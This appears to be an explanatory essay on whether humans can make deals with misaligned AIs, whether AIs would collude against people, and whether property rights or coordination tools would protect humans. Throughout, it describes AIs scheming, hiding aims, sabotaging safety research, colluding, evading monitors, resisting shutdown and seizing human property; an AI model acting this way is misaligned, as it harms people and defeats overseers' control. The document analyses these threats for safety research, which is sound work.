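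Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rejected the whole idea, arguing that people without enhanced minds can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they can neither check nor enforce it. Ruthenis expected the AI to betray them as soon as they stopped being useful, and to rig any tool it gave them for checking its promises. The argument resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humans couldn't join a project to build a shared successor, and both are strongest when the gap in ability between humans and AIs is very large.

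Kokotajlo asked Davidson for a five-page story in which people win this way. He had earlier asked Buterin for the same thing, predicting that anyone who tried would run into problems with the order of events. For instance, people might need a trustworthy AI to evaluate the offers before anyone had built one.

### When the human offer wins

A small model separates the points on which Davidson and Finnveden disagree. Suppose an AI cares only about its share of future resources, values every extra percentage point equally, and gets nothing if a plot fails. Joining the plot is worth

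chance of success × promised share × chance that its allies honour the promise.

The human offer is worth the share people promise multiplied by the chance they deliver it. The figures in the table are invented. Every row has three plotters except the third, which has ten.

| Chance the plot succeeds | AI's promised share | Chance its allies honour it | What the plot is worth | Offer needed if people are 80% likely to pay | Offer needed if people are 20% likely to pay |
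|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 | 90% | 15% | 19% | 75% |
| 50% | 1/3 | 50% | 8.3% | 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 1/10 | 90% | 4.5% | 6% | 23% |
| 90% | 1/3 | 90% | 27% | 34% | none is enough |
| 1% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The second row reflects Davidson's view that lawbreakers' promises are hard to trust. Distrust among the plotters nearly halves what humans must offer to win one of them over. The fourth row, where the plot is very likely to succeed, is closer to Ruthenis's position. If the AI also thinks humans will probably break their word, even offering it everything isn't enough.

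GideonF's offer of 80% would be worth 64% to an AI that thinks there is an 80% chance people will keep their word, which is more than any plot in the table. If the AI puts that chance at 20%, the offer is worth only 16%, barely more than the first plot and less than the fourth. An offer that large also means giving up most of the future. Finnveden thinks that anyone whose hopes depend on offering large shares should say so, because giving up those shares would itself be a serious loss.

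#### AIs that want little

The price falls sharply if the AI has diminishing returns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have them, and uses an example in which wealth of w dollars gives an AI a utility of

1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>.

The first $100 gives this AI 63% of all the utility it could get from wealth, and $394 gives it 98.06%. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks people are 51% likely to pay, it would accept about $394, because 0.51 × 0.9806 is slightly more than 0.5. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would need an offer of nearly the whole universe. Spread over time, $394 comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

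The same utility function changes the figures in the table. In the first row, the plot has a 45% chance of both succeeding and paying out. If people are 80% likely to pay, about $83 is enough. If they are 20% likely to pay, no sum is enough, because even unlimited money would give the AI only a 20% chance of being satisfied. With AIs like this, people gain much more by making the offer believable than by raising it.

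Forethought doesn't expect training to produce such a precise utility function, but the method tolerates some error. An AI that is 10,000 times less averse to risk would still accept about $3.94 million, which people might gladly pay for very capable work. The method fails, however, when an AI is so sure of winning that people can't convince it that payment is more likely than victory.

#### Cheating and collecting anyway

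The table also assumes that people pay only AIs that stayed loyal. Cleo Nardo's *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* drops that assumption. In the model, an AI that plots and fails may go undetected and still collect its reward, and monitors may wrongly accuse a loyal AI.

Suppose an AI has an all-or-nothing goal, which it will achieve if it takes over or if people pay up. It has a 30% chance of taking over. Monitors catch 80% of failed plotters and wrongly accuse 10% of loyal AIs. If t is the chance that people honour the deal, plotting gives the AI a

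0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × t

chance of achieving its goal, and loyalty gives it 0.9t. Loyalty is better if t is above about 39%. If the monitors catch only 20% of failed plotters, t has to be above about 88%. Offers therefore work much better when people can tell who kept the bargain. If monitors accuse loyal AIs often enough, a more believable offer can even increase the incentive to plot, because a failed plotter becomes more likely to get the reward than an AI that behaved.

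How people reward an AI also matters. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that the reward must improve the AI's best cooperative option more than its best rogue one. Computing power handed over in advance might fail this test, since the AI could use it in a takeover attempt.

### Making an offer that an AI can believe

Courts help less than Davidson's argument suggests, because an AI isn't a legal person and can't sue. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) gives the example of a bank account that people open for an AI. Even if the AI has the password and can see that the money has arrived, it has reason to fear that someone will take the money without its consent.

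One way round this is to make the enforceable promise to a person. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) sets out a scheme in which the AI relies on a human who has a contract with the AI company. If the company breaks its promise, that person can go to court like any other creditor. The AI has to trust the person and expect the courts to survive, but it doesn't have to trust the company or believe that judges will protect AIs.

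Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests that an AI company could donate money to a foundation, earmarked for a particular AI, with trustees representing that AI's interests. (A schemer is an AI that hides its aims while working towards them.) Much of the money could stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have a stake in people staying in control.

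But an AI first has to know that the offer is real. Its developers control what it learns in training and much of what it sees afterwards. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) notes that the foundation's website could be a page the company made up, and the signed contract a forged PDF. Developers do run tests in which they deceive AIs, so this suspicion is reasonable.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) aims to let AIs trust a company when it makes a genuine offer. In one version, the company attaches a special tag to honest messages and compensates AIs it has deceived during safety tests. AIs would have little reason to trust the tag if the company ever used it in a lie, so the company has to give up some tests it might want to run.

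*A taxonomy of barriers* makes a more optimistic case that an AI could work this out for itself. An AI that does advanced AI research inside a company needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, including how hard it is to plant false beliefs in an AI. It could then judge whether faking the evidence for an offer would have taken more resources than honouring the offer. Everything it knows might still be false, but then none of its choices would help it much, so it may as well act as if the world is roughly as it seems.

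#### Who can promise what

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over the world. All of humanity, present and future, might rationally give it 11% of the future in exchange for not trying. But future people can't make agreements, and people alive now have no power to commit future people's resources. *A taxonomy of barriers* uses this kind of case to argue that the people who can make a deal with an AI may have too little to offer. It recommends deals that both sides can complete quickly. For example, a company could make an irreversible payment in return for something it can check immediately, such as evidence that the AI is misaligned.

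That avoids much of Finnveden's objection about binding governments, but it limits what people can buy, because they can't immediately check a promise such as never attempting a takeover. People may also have to pay a lot for evidence of misalignment. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that an AI that confesses invites its developers to modify it or withdraw it from use. Any payment has to make up for that loss.

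There is a little experimental evidence on how an AI responds to real offers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would stop deceiving them if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions they also promised up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed Claude's behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work. The experiment suggests that a model may prefer to object rather than deceive, but it is weaker evidence that people can buy its cooperation.

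Offers can also create the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer notes that if a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

### Are misaligned AIs rivals?

There also has to be an informer of the kind Davidson describes. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people can make informers likely by how they set AIs to work. Collusion is easiest when there are few AIs, they have similar histories and aims, they can communicate freely, and they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier if a plot can survive one AI's refusal to join. Drexler recommends reversing each of these conditions.

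A company designing a power station could ask several AIs for proposals and several others to look for faults in them. Any one of the critics could expose a dishonest proposal. Drexler stresses that companies have ordinary reasons to work like this, since competition and independent criticism improve the answers. The original argument concerns systems that answer questions, so it applies less clearly to AIs that already control money, factories or weapons.

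If AIs decide independently whether to report a plot, having more of them makes a report much more likely. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 86% with three AIs, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. But if the twenty are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 95%, the same as with one. Abram Demski raised this problem in the 2025 thread. Even hundreds of leading AI companies would be training their systems with similar methods on similar data. Developers could vary the training, though that might make some of the AIs less capable.

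Economists have begun to study related arrangements formally. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider AIs whose aims and abilities are unknown and assume an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. Their examples include scoring AIs against their peers and linking their rewards so that the AIs compete. Such rewards motivate only AIs that expect to keep needing them, and a successful takeover would end that need.

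#### The common interest against people

Critics of Drexler's approach reply that AIs don't need similar goals to want the same thing now. Suppose people may soon switch off both the AI that wants paperclips and the AI that wants staples, and each AI values controlling the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If people switch them off, each gets 0. If the AIs remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss even though they disagree completely about what to do with the universe.

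The two AIs would be true enemies only if each lost whatever the other gained. If the clip AI scored its rival's victory as −1, the coin toss would be worth 0 to it, the same as being switched off. But an AI that only wants clips has no reason to prefer an empty universe to one full of staples. Critics add that if twenty AIs are much smarter than their human supervisors and can all gain by cooperating, the supervisors would be rash to assume they can prevent it.

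The coin toss shows that AIs can do better by plotting together than by being switched off, but not that plotting beats a good human offer. Suppose the clip AI, the staple AI and humanity are competing for 100 units of resources, and any two of them can defeat the third. The AIs agree to take 50 each. People can then offer the clip AI 60 and keep 40. The staple AI, which now gets nothing, can offer the clip AI 70 and keep 30. No agreement is safe from a better offer, because any pair can get 100 by acting together, and no division of 100 gives every pair that much. An alliance will last only if its members can commit to refusing new offers, so the ability to make binding promises matters more than having similar goals.

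Colonial history has examples for and against Davidson's argument. Colonial powers fought each other for territory and competed for local allies, as it would predict. Some local peoples fared better than others, partly because of the allies they chose. But few ended up better off than before the colonisers came. One explanation is that rival colonisers understood each other better than either understood the local people, and could negotiate with each other faster.

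#### Early AIs

People are in the strongest bargaining position with AIs that are too weak to take over and expect newer models to replace them. *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The table's last row describes such an AI, which would accept an offer of 1.5% of the future even if it thought people were only 20% likely to honour the deal.

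Humans can negotiate with an early AI now, but a later AI can't, because it doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research calls this a "massive asymmetric advantage" for humans. An early AI that helped a later one to take over would have to hope that the later AI shared its goals or would reward it. If developers change the training data between generations, the early AI has less reason to expect its successors to share its goals. In return for a share of the future from humans, the early AI could stop sabotaging safety research, or show people how it had been misleading them so that they could guard against its successors.

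Such deals may be useful only for a short time. *A taxonomy of barriers* describes a hypothetical future model, Claude 6, that Anthropic at first controls so well that the company gets everything it wants from the model without paying. After one sudden jump in ability, Claude 6 is so powerful and ambitious that even $100 billion wouldn't buy its cooperation. A deal would then never be both necessary and possible.

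## The case that shared property law protects people who coordinate less well

To make a deal with an AI, people need something it wants and a way to make their offer believable. Property law might protect them even if they had neither. If AIs rely on property law to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law covers humans, then an AI that robs humans damages a system it needs.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. He compared living alongside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't expect to have useful skills there, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law and respect retirees' savings. On this view, whether robots share human values matters less than whether they obey the law. If the law that settles robots' disputes with each other also covers humans, humans could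 live comfortably on even a modest income in a very rich universe.

The argument depends on the same law covering both humans and AIs. Retirees living abroad, for example, are safer if the locals rely on the same law and would be alarmed by a court that let people take the retirees' savings. Later writers disagree about what would make AIs keep humans under the law they use with each other.

### Trade as a reason for peace

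Present law treats an AI as its owner's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this makes conflict likely. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack, because each side gets more by attacking whether or not the other does.

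A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish it. A right not to be switched off might help, but only if the payoffs are right. Suppose a one-sided attack on an AI is worth 5,000 to humans, and they exploit the AI but leave it 1,500 of that. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no split would satisfy both, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

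Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and benefits both sides. In the model, each side gains 3 from a trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

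That calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Discounting could make peace fail however many trades there are, although Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth d times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value trades a year away at 80% or more of today's. An AI that sees a 25% chance each year of a newer model replacing it would discount future trades too heavily.

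Even patient parties could end up fighting, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think that law can help by giving each side a reason to expect peace. They point to evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Religious conflict is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace.

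The protection will last only if AIs keep wanting to buy human work. They might, even after they become better than humans at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers by controlling robots, but that would take chips away from the search for primes, so it hires people. If it were short of energy instead, people would be using up what it needed most, and it would do better to seize the power stations.

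Salib and Goldstein oppose letting AIs copy themselves without oversight. They warn that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, legal rights might stop giving them a reason to keep humans safe. Better coordination among AIs could therefore end the protection these rights give humans, even while human work still had value.

### Owners with nothing to sell

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals could earn wages and own property. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Under his proposal, people would not need work to sell, because they could live entirely off land, shares and other assets. He argues that people would be safe because robbing them would unsettle every other owner, including the AIs.

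Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the states hold back mainly because owners everywhere would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. He calls secure property a focal point, meaning a solution people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

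In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, Daniel Filan questioned how far the comparison applies. Alaskans would put up some fight, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. Very capable AIs might not see themselves as similar to people who produce nothing.

Assadi also cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation and took peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. A civil war caused some of this. The Bolsheviks were also attacking private property in general, so the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when a majority robs one clearly marked group and leaves everyone else alone.

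Assadi argues well against the view that respect for property is a human instinct that AIs would lack. Many hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and they ridicule, shun or even murder one who persistently refuses. If people learned to respect property because it was useful, AIs could too, but they would then respect it only as long as it was useful to them.

#### How much fear is enough

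Suppose an AI owns assets worth 100 and would gain 5 from robbing humans. If the robbery raises its later risk of losing everything by 8 percentage points, the expected loss of 8 exceeds the gain, so it abstains. If the risk rises by only 2 points, it goes ahead. It breaks even at 5 points, or slightly less if it would also lose what it stole.

Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually, thinks they would gain very little from theft. If AIs were much better workers than humans, they could become far richer just by selling their labour, and would then have more to lose from weak property rights than they could take from people. He compares humans to people over 80. Societies could seize their wealth, but younger people would then fear for their own old age. AIs could have a similar fear, since they too may become obsolete.

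In the illustration, if the AI's gain from robbing humans is 0.1 instead of 5, adding just over 0.1 percentage points to its risk of losing everything is enough to deter it. The temptation is greatest early on, while humans still own most things. An AI that owns 100 and could take 300 would gain from robbing humans unless doing so added about 75 percentage points to that risk, though at that stage it may be too weak to succeed.

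### Why rulers and majorities respect rights

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about why rulers who could rob their citizens often don't. Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats enforcing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and loses power if both resist.

Suppose each group owns 8, resistance costs a group 1, and the ruler tries to take 3 from each. If both groups resist, the ruler fails and each group has 7. If neither resists, each has 5. A group that resists alone loses its 3 anyway and ends up with 4, so each will resist only if it expects the other to.

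The ruler can do better by taking 3 from group B and giving 1 of it to group A. A then has 9 if it stays quiet and only 7 if it helps B, so it stays quiet. A has a reason to help only if it looks ahead. If B refuses to help next time, the ruler can take 3 from A in every later period, and A soon loses more than the 2 it gained. Weingast finds that citizens have difficulty resolving this kind of asymmetry without central direction. Rights are stable only when respecting them is in the ruler's interest.

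In Assadi's argument, humans are group B and the weaker AIs are group A. But A protects B partly because it will need B's help later, and humans who can neither fight nor produce can't help. The AIs would then have to hold back because of what other AIs would conclude about them.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast study law that has no central enforcer. Ordinary citizens punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. For this to work, the citizens need a shared way of deciding what deserves punishment. AIs would need one too, but they could agree on one that punishes robbing an AI and permits robbing a human.

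Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws can restrain governments through their administrators. An official who receives an illegal order is more likely to refuse if they expect that colleagues, who know the same law, will probably refuse too. Robbing humans might also require the help of many AIs, such as those running banks, land registries and police forces. Each might refuse to help if it expected the others to refuse. If copies of one AI held all these jobs, they would have much less trouble agreeing to take part.

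A leading AI would also have to convince its helpers that it would reward them. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Roger Myerson (2008) calls a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters a central problem in politics. This temptation makes plots harder to organise, but the plotters could solve the problem with rules that protect only each other.

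Selective protection has been common in history. According to the economists John Wallis and Douglass North, it is only in the last three centuries that elites in some societies have given up their privileges and accepted rules that apply equally to all citizens. They argue that special privileges are harmful because they make rules worse at coordinating specialised work. AIs would have reason to avoid that harm among themselves, but excluding humans might do them little harm once humans no longer did any of the work.

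### How AIs could agree to rob only humans

In the illustration, the AI abstained because robbing humans added 8 points to its risk of losing everything. Suppose 1 of those points comes from human retaliation and 7 come from other AIs, which might stop trusting it or start robbing each other. If better tools let the AIs agree to rob only humans, and check that they all keep to the agreement, the 7 might fall to 1. Robbing humans would then add only 2 points of risk for a gain of 5, so the AI would go ahead.

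Humans could use the same tools to organise their resistance, but they would have to add more than 3 points of risk to deter the AI again. So a technology that helps everyone can still remove the protection if it helps AIs set themselves apart from humans more than it helps humans resist.

Assadi accepts that people are safe only if AIs would lose by moving to a different focal point. He considers systems that protect one dominant AI, only the best coordinators, or only AIs.

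#### Property for one dominant AI

An AI that could defeat everyone and supply all its own needs would not have to worry about other owners. Assadi thinks such an AI is unlikely to appear suddenly. That forecast depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software could progress faster and faster for a while, and if it is below 1, the acceleration dies out.

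Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that r was above 1 in recent years. But progress in those years also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not keep pace with a sudden acceleration. He therefore gives such an acceleration a 5–10% chance, and grants that property rights would not help if it happened. He puts the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

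Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether one AI would dominate. They think this uncertainty already counts against any plan that relies on several AIs having trouble coordinating.

#### Property for superior coordinators

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai replies to Hanson that AIs able to merge their goals will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. There would then be no shared law to protect humans, and working to preserve today's institutions would probably be futile. Dai's argument does not assume that one AI is dominant at the start.

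Dai proposes that AIs merge by building a successor to pursue a compromise between their goals. Assadi told Filan that he saw no point in merging, but he was thinking partly of averaging the weights of two neural networks. A stronger reply is that AIs will still have private information and commitment problems, even if they coordinate better than people do. Assadi argues that neural networks are too opaque for AIs to verify everything, and that even an AI they built together to enforce an agreement might contain a hidden flaw. Any AIs that stayed outside a merger would still need rules for dealing with it and with each other.

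People who coordinate better don't always steal from those who coordinate less well. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people with software and legal structures that someone selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't seize the ice cream. Assadi concludes that people can trade at whatever level they understand, provided that both sides started in the same property system. But Amazon also has to obey a government stronger than itself. The comparison with AIs would be closer if the ice cream seller had to rely on a group of companies like Amazon to write the law and run the police.

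Assadi points out that even conquerors have rarely taken everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. When the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, an adviser persuaded them to tax the population instead. These cases support Salib and Goldstein's version of the argument better than Assadi's. The Mongols spared people whose work they could tax, and AIs would have no such reason to spare humans who had nothing to contribute.

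Tasmania is the case that worries Assadi most. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says its small population gradually lost many technologies. In the 19th century, British settlers killed many Tasmanians and took all their land, and the authorities removed most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi considers this the clearest case in which taking everything served the interests of those who did it. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and to the fact that the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with and no legal system in common with the settlers. He therefore wants AIs to join the human economy gradually, before the gap becomes that wide.

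#### Step changes in coordination

Joining early may not be enough if AIs later discover a way of coordinating that humans can't use. Filan pointed out that language and trade already separate humans from other animals in this way, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans had found every such advance. AIs might, for example, be able to easily simulate a potential partner in many situations before agreeing to work with it. Assadi agreed that someone starting a business would love to know in advance whether a partner would defraud them.

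Assadi gave several answers. There may be no further step of this kind, or humans may be able to upgrade themselves enough to take it. Simulation might also work on people, perhaps with a model trained on data about them. If only some AIs could take the step, the others would have reason to defend humans, since they could be the next to lose their property.

Filan accepted that AIs might be able to simulate people, but thought that simulating other AIs would take far fewer resources. Assadi said this difference might be a reason not to hire humans, but doubted it would be a reason to put the whole property system at risk by robbing them.

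#### Property for AIs only

AIs could also protect only each other because they are AIs, whatever their skills. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could happen without any AI looking untrustworthy. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that the farmer steals from neighbours. Humans also took what they wanted from dodos without losing trust in each other.

They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions. They claim that this arrangement wouldn't last, though they don't claim to know how the people would take over.

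Assadi answered that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. In an example he took from the researcher Katja Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes if someone could explain the job and the pay to them. Filan objected that many animals seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing themselves. He added that most people who eat pork have never considered that more powerful beings might one day follow their example, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have considered this, and most of them still eat meat.

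Slavery in the United States is a harder case, because everyone involved could talk, trade and keep promises. From the 1700s to the mid-1800s, white Americans had fairly secure property rights while the law treated millions of Black people as property. Critics of the property argument say that such a system can last if the privileged group has enough force and it is clear who belongs to the group. A white landowner could see others enslaved without expecting to be enslaved himself, and an AI could be just as confident that it would never be treated as humans were, because it would never become human.

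Sceptics reply that obvious group differences often don't determine who sides with whom. White Germans fought white Englishmen, and both looked for allies among more distant peoples. Assadi likewise expects alliances that mix humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights is the surest way to unite them against humans, and points to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately. In 1804, after Haiti won its independence, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

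Slavery differs from what the critics fear from AIs because slaveholders mostly kept people out of a property system that had never included them, while AIs would have to throw out existing owners. The removal of the Cherokees is a closer parallel. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a similar system of government, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to Oklahoma.

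Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were costly. But the distrust was largely limited to the tribes. Settlers kept buying land and investing in it, so the removal did not set off the general loss of confidence that is supposed to protect humans from AIs.

Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which aimed to teach the tribes to farm more intensively so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. The United States would then acquire the rest through partly forced sales. Assadi calls this economically rational, though not necessarily just. So AIs could have good reason not to take everything people own, but still find it worthwhile to take most of it.

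### Whether every AI fears being next

Filan asked why AIs couldn't adopt a rule that owners who do useful work keep their property and the rest lose it. A productive AI would lose nothing under that rule today. Assadi answered that such an AI would eventually become obsolete too, while still owning its savings. Robbing people for being useless would set a precedent that later AIs could use against it.

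The argument holds as long as AIs expect better ones to follow. Suppose everyone knew that the fifth generation of AIs would be the last. The fifth would have no successors to fear, so it could rob the fourth. The fourth would expect this however well it treated the third, so it would gain nothing by setting a good example. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, so even the first would have no such reason to respect humans' property. This reasoning fails if no generation can be sure that it is the last, which may be the usual situation. Assadi adds that changing fashions and social habits could make even technically perfect AIs obsolete.

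AIs that are sure of their own future might still need weaker AIs. Filan imagined a top group that does 60% of all work, with weaker AIs doing the other 40%. If the top group robbed humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay. Suppose the top group pays them 40 a year and could take 5 from humans. If the robbery frightens the weaker AIs into demanding 15% more, the top group pays an extra 6 in the first year alone, which is more than it took.

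But the top group might prefer to rob the weaker AIs as well and run copies of itself on their computers. Conquest is more tempting for AIs than it was for the Americans who conquered Alaska, because those Americans couldn't fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers before the top group could take them, and that an economy may always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs. Filan thought valuable computers might become much harder to destroy.

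A robbery could also happen even if it wasn't in most AIs' interests. Filan supposed that each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, and that the first robbery makes others more likely. If the AIs act independently, the chance of at least one robbery is 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. Assadi proposes that AIs police each other, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. Better coordination would help them do this, as long as they still counted robbing humans as a crime.

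## The case that humans have more to gain from coordination tools

On the optimistic view, humans would gain more than AIs from better coordination tools because they start further behind. AIs may coordinate well without much help, by copying themselves or reading each other's code. People are slow and numerous, and they can't easily share a secret without losing control of it. Humans can also organise against AIs with the same tools that AIs could use to agree on robbing them.

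Much of the difficulty people have in coordinating comes from the size of the group. If 300 people each write 200 words about a shared decision, each of them needs about four hours to read what everyone else wrote. An AI could read it all, ask follow-up questions and send everyone a one-page summary. Secrecy is another obstacle. A company might be willing to prove to a rival that it isn't running a certain project, but a human inspector who checked would also learn about its other projects.

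Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of its 2026 series of design sketches, describes six tools that could help with such problems. Forethought doesn't claim that humans would gain more than AIs, but it points out that the tools could help groups that face particular barriers today much more than other groups.

Some invented figures show how better coordination tools could favour humans. Suppose humans could make 100 deals with each other every year, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and AIs could make 100 similar deals among themselves. Arranging a deal costs humans 60 and AIs 10, so humans make 40 deals and AIs make 90. A tool that halves everyone's costs adds 30 human deals but only 5 AI deals. After costs, the tool makes humans better off by 1,665 a year and AIs by 465.

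Humans gain more from the tool in absolute terms, although AIs still make more deals. But the example assumes that the tool cuts both sides' costs by the same proportion. A tool that also let AIs merge for the first time might be worth far more to them than 465. The example also counts every deal between humans as a gain for humans, even an agreement to fix prices.

### How the tools would work

#### Automated negotiation

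Each party has an AI delegate, which reads the relevant documents and asks the party what it wants. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediator, an AI system run by a trusted third party. Both sides can tell the mediator things in confidence, and it searches for deals that both would like. Each party gets back a proposal, with an explanation of the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. The party can accept or send its delegate back with further instructions.

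The mediator can't always make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a seller would accept 40, a buyer would pay 60, and the mediator splits the difference. If both tell the truth, the price is 50. If the seller claims to need 55, the price rises to 57.5. But if the buyer's real limit is 50, the same lie prevents a deal that would have benefited both. Forethought accepts that no mediator can entirely remove the temptation to lie without giving up many good deals. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, or in which parties can't easily tell when it would.

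Researchers have begun testing AI delegates, but Forethought thinks high-stakes negotiations need better security than anyone can provide today. Developers also don't know how to make a delegate reliably serve its client's deeper interests instead of telling the client what they want to hear. Forethought suggests using delegates first for minor matters like the temperature of an office.

#### Arbitration

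Cheap arbitration could make deals possible even if the parties never use it. Suppose a designer and a client would each gain 300 from a job, but there is a 5% chance of a dispute that would cost each of them 10,000 in court. The expected cost to each is 500, so they don't sign. If an AI arbitrator would settle the dispute for 100 each, the expected cost falls to 5, and the job goes ahead.

In Forethought's design, the arbitrator reads the contract before anyone signs it, points out vague terms and checks that both parties agree with its interpretation. If a dispute arises, it collects documents, payment records and messages, and interviews both sides. It then considers the case from each party's perspective and under existing law, and gives a decision with reasons. It might also release money the parties had placed in escrow. Either party could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated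 review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

Language models can already do basic versions of most of this. Forethought doubts that their judgement is good enough for high-stakes cases, and says they lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. Nobody can yet show that an AI arbitrator is neutral enough for the full version, and courts would have to recognise its decisions. One way to build trust would be to run it alongside human arbitrators, with only the humans' decisions binding.

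#### Confidential verification

Suppose company A wants to prove something to company B without showing B its files. They jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both companies, along with whether it had enough access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Finally, the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

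Forethought considers this one of the hardest tools to build, because the most useful versions must be extremely reliable. It suggests starting with financial audits or checks on where a product's materials came from. More ambitious versions would use secure hardware, so the companies wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the auditor.

An auditor that only reads what A provides can be fooled by forged records, which generative AI makes easy to produce. When a reader raised this problem, one of the sketches' authors replied that the auditor would have to investigate actively, perhaps with robots and cameras. Forging documents is much easier than faking a whole world that stays consistent while someone explores it. The reader objected that many agreements depend on questions that can't be settled with cameras, such as whether a series of actions counts as compliance or evasion.

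### An early test of AI mediation

In April and May 2023, Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants gave their opinions on social and political questions, and the system tried to write a statement that the whole group could support.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that used two language models. One drafted possible statements, and the other predicted how strongly participants would endorse them. Participants then criticised the resulting statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

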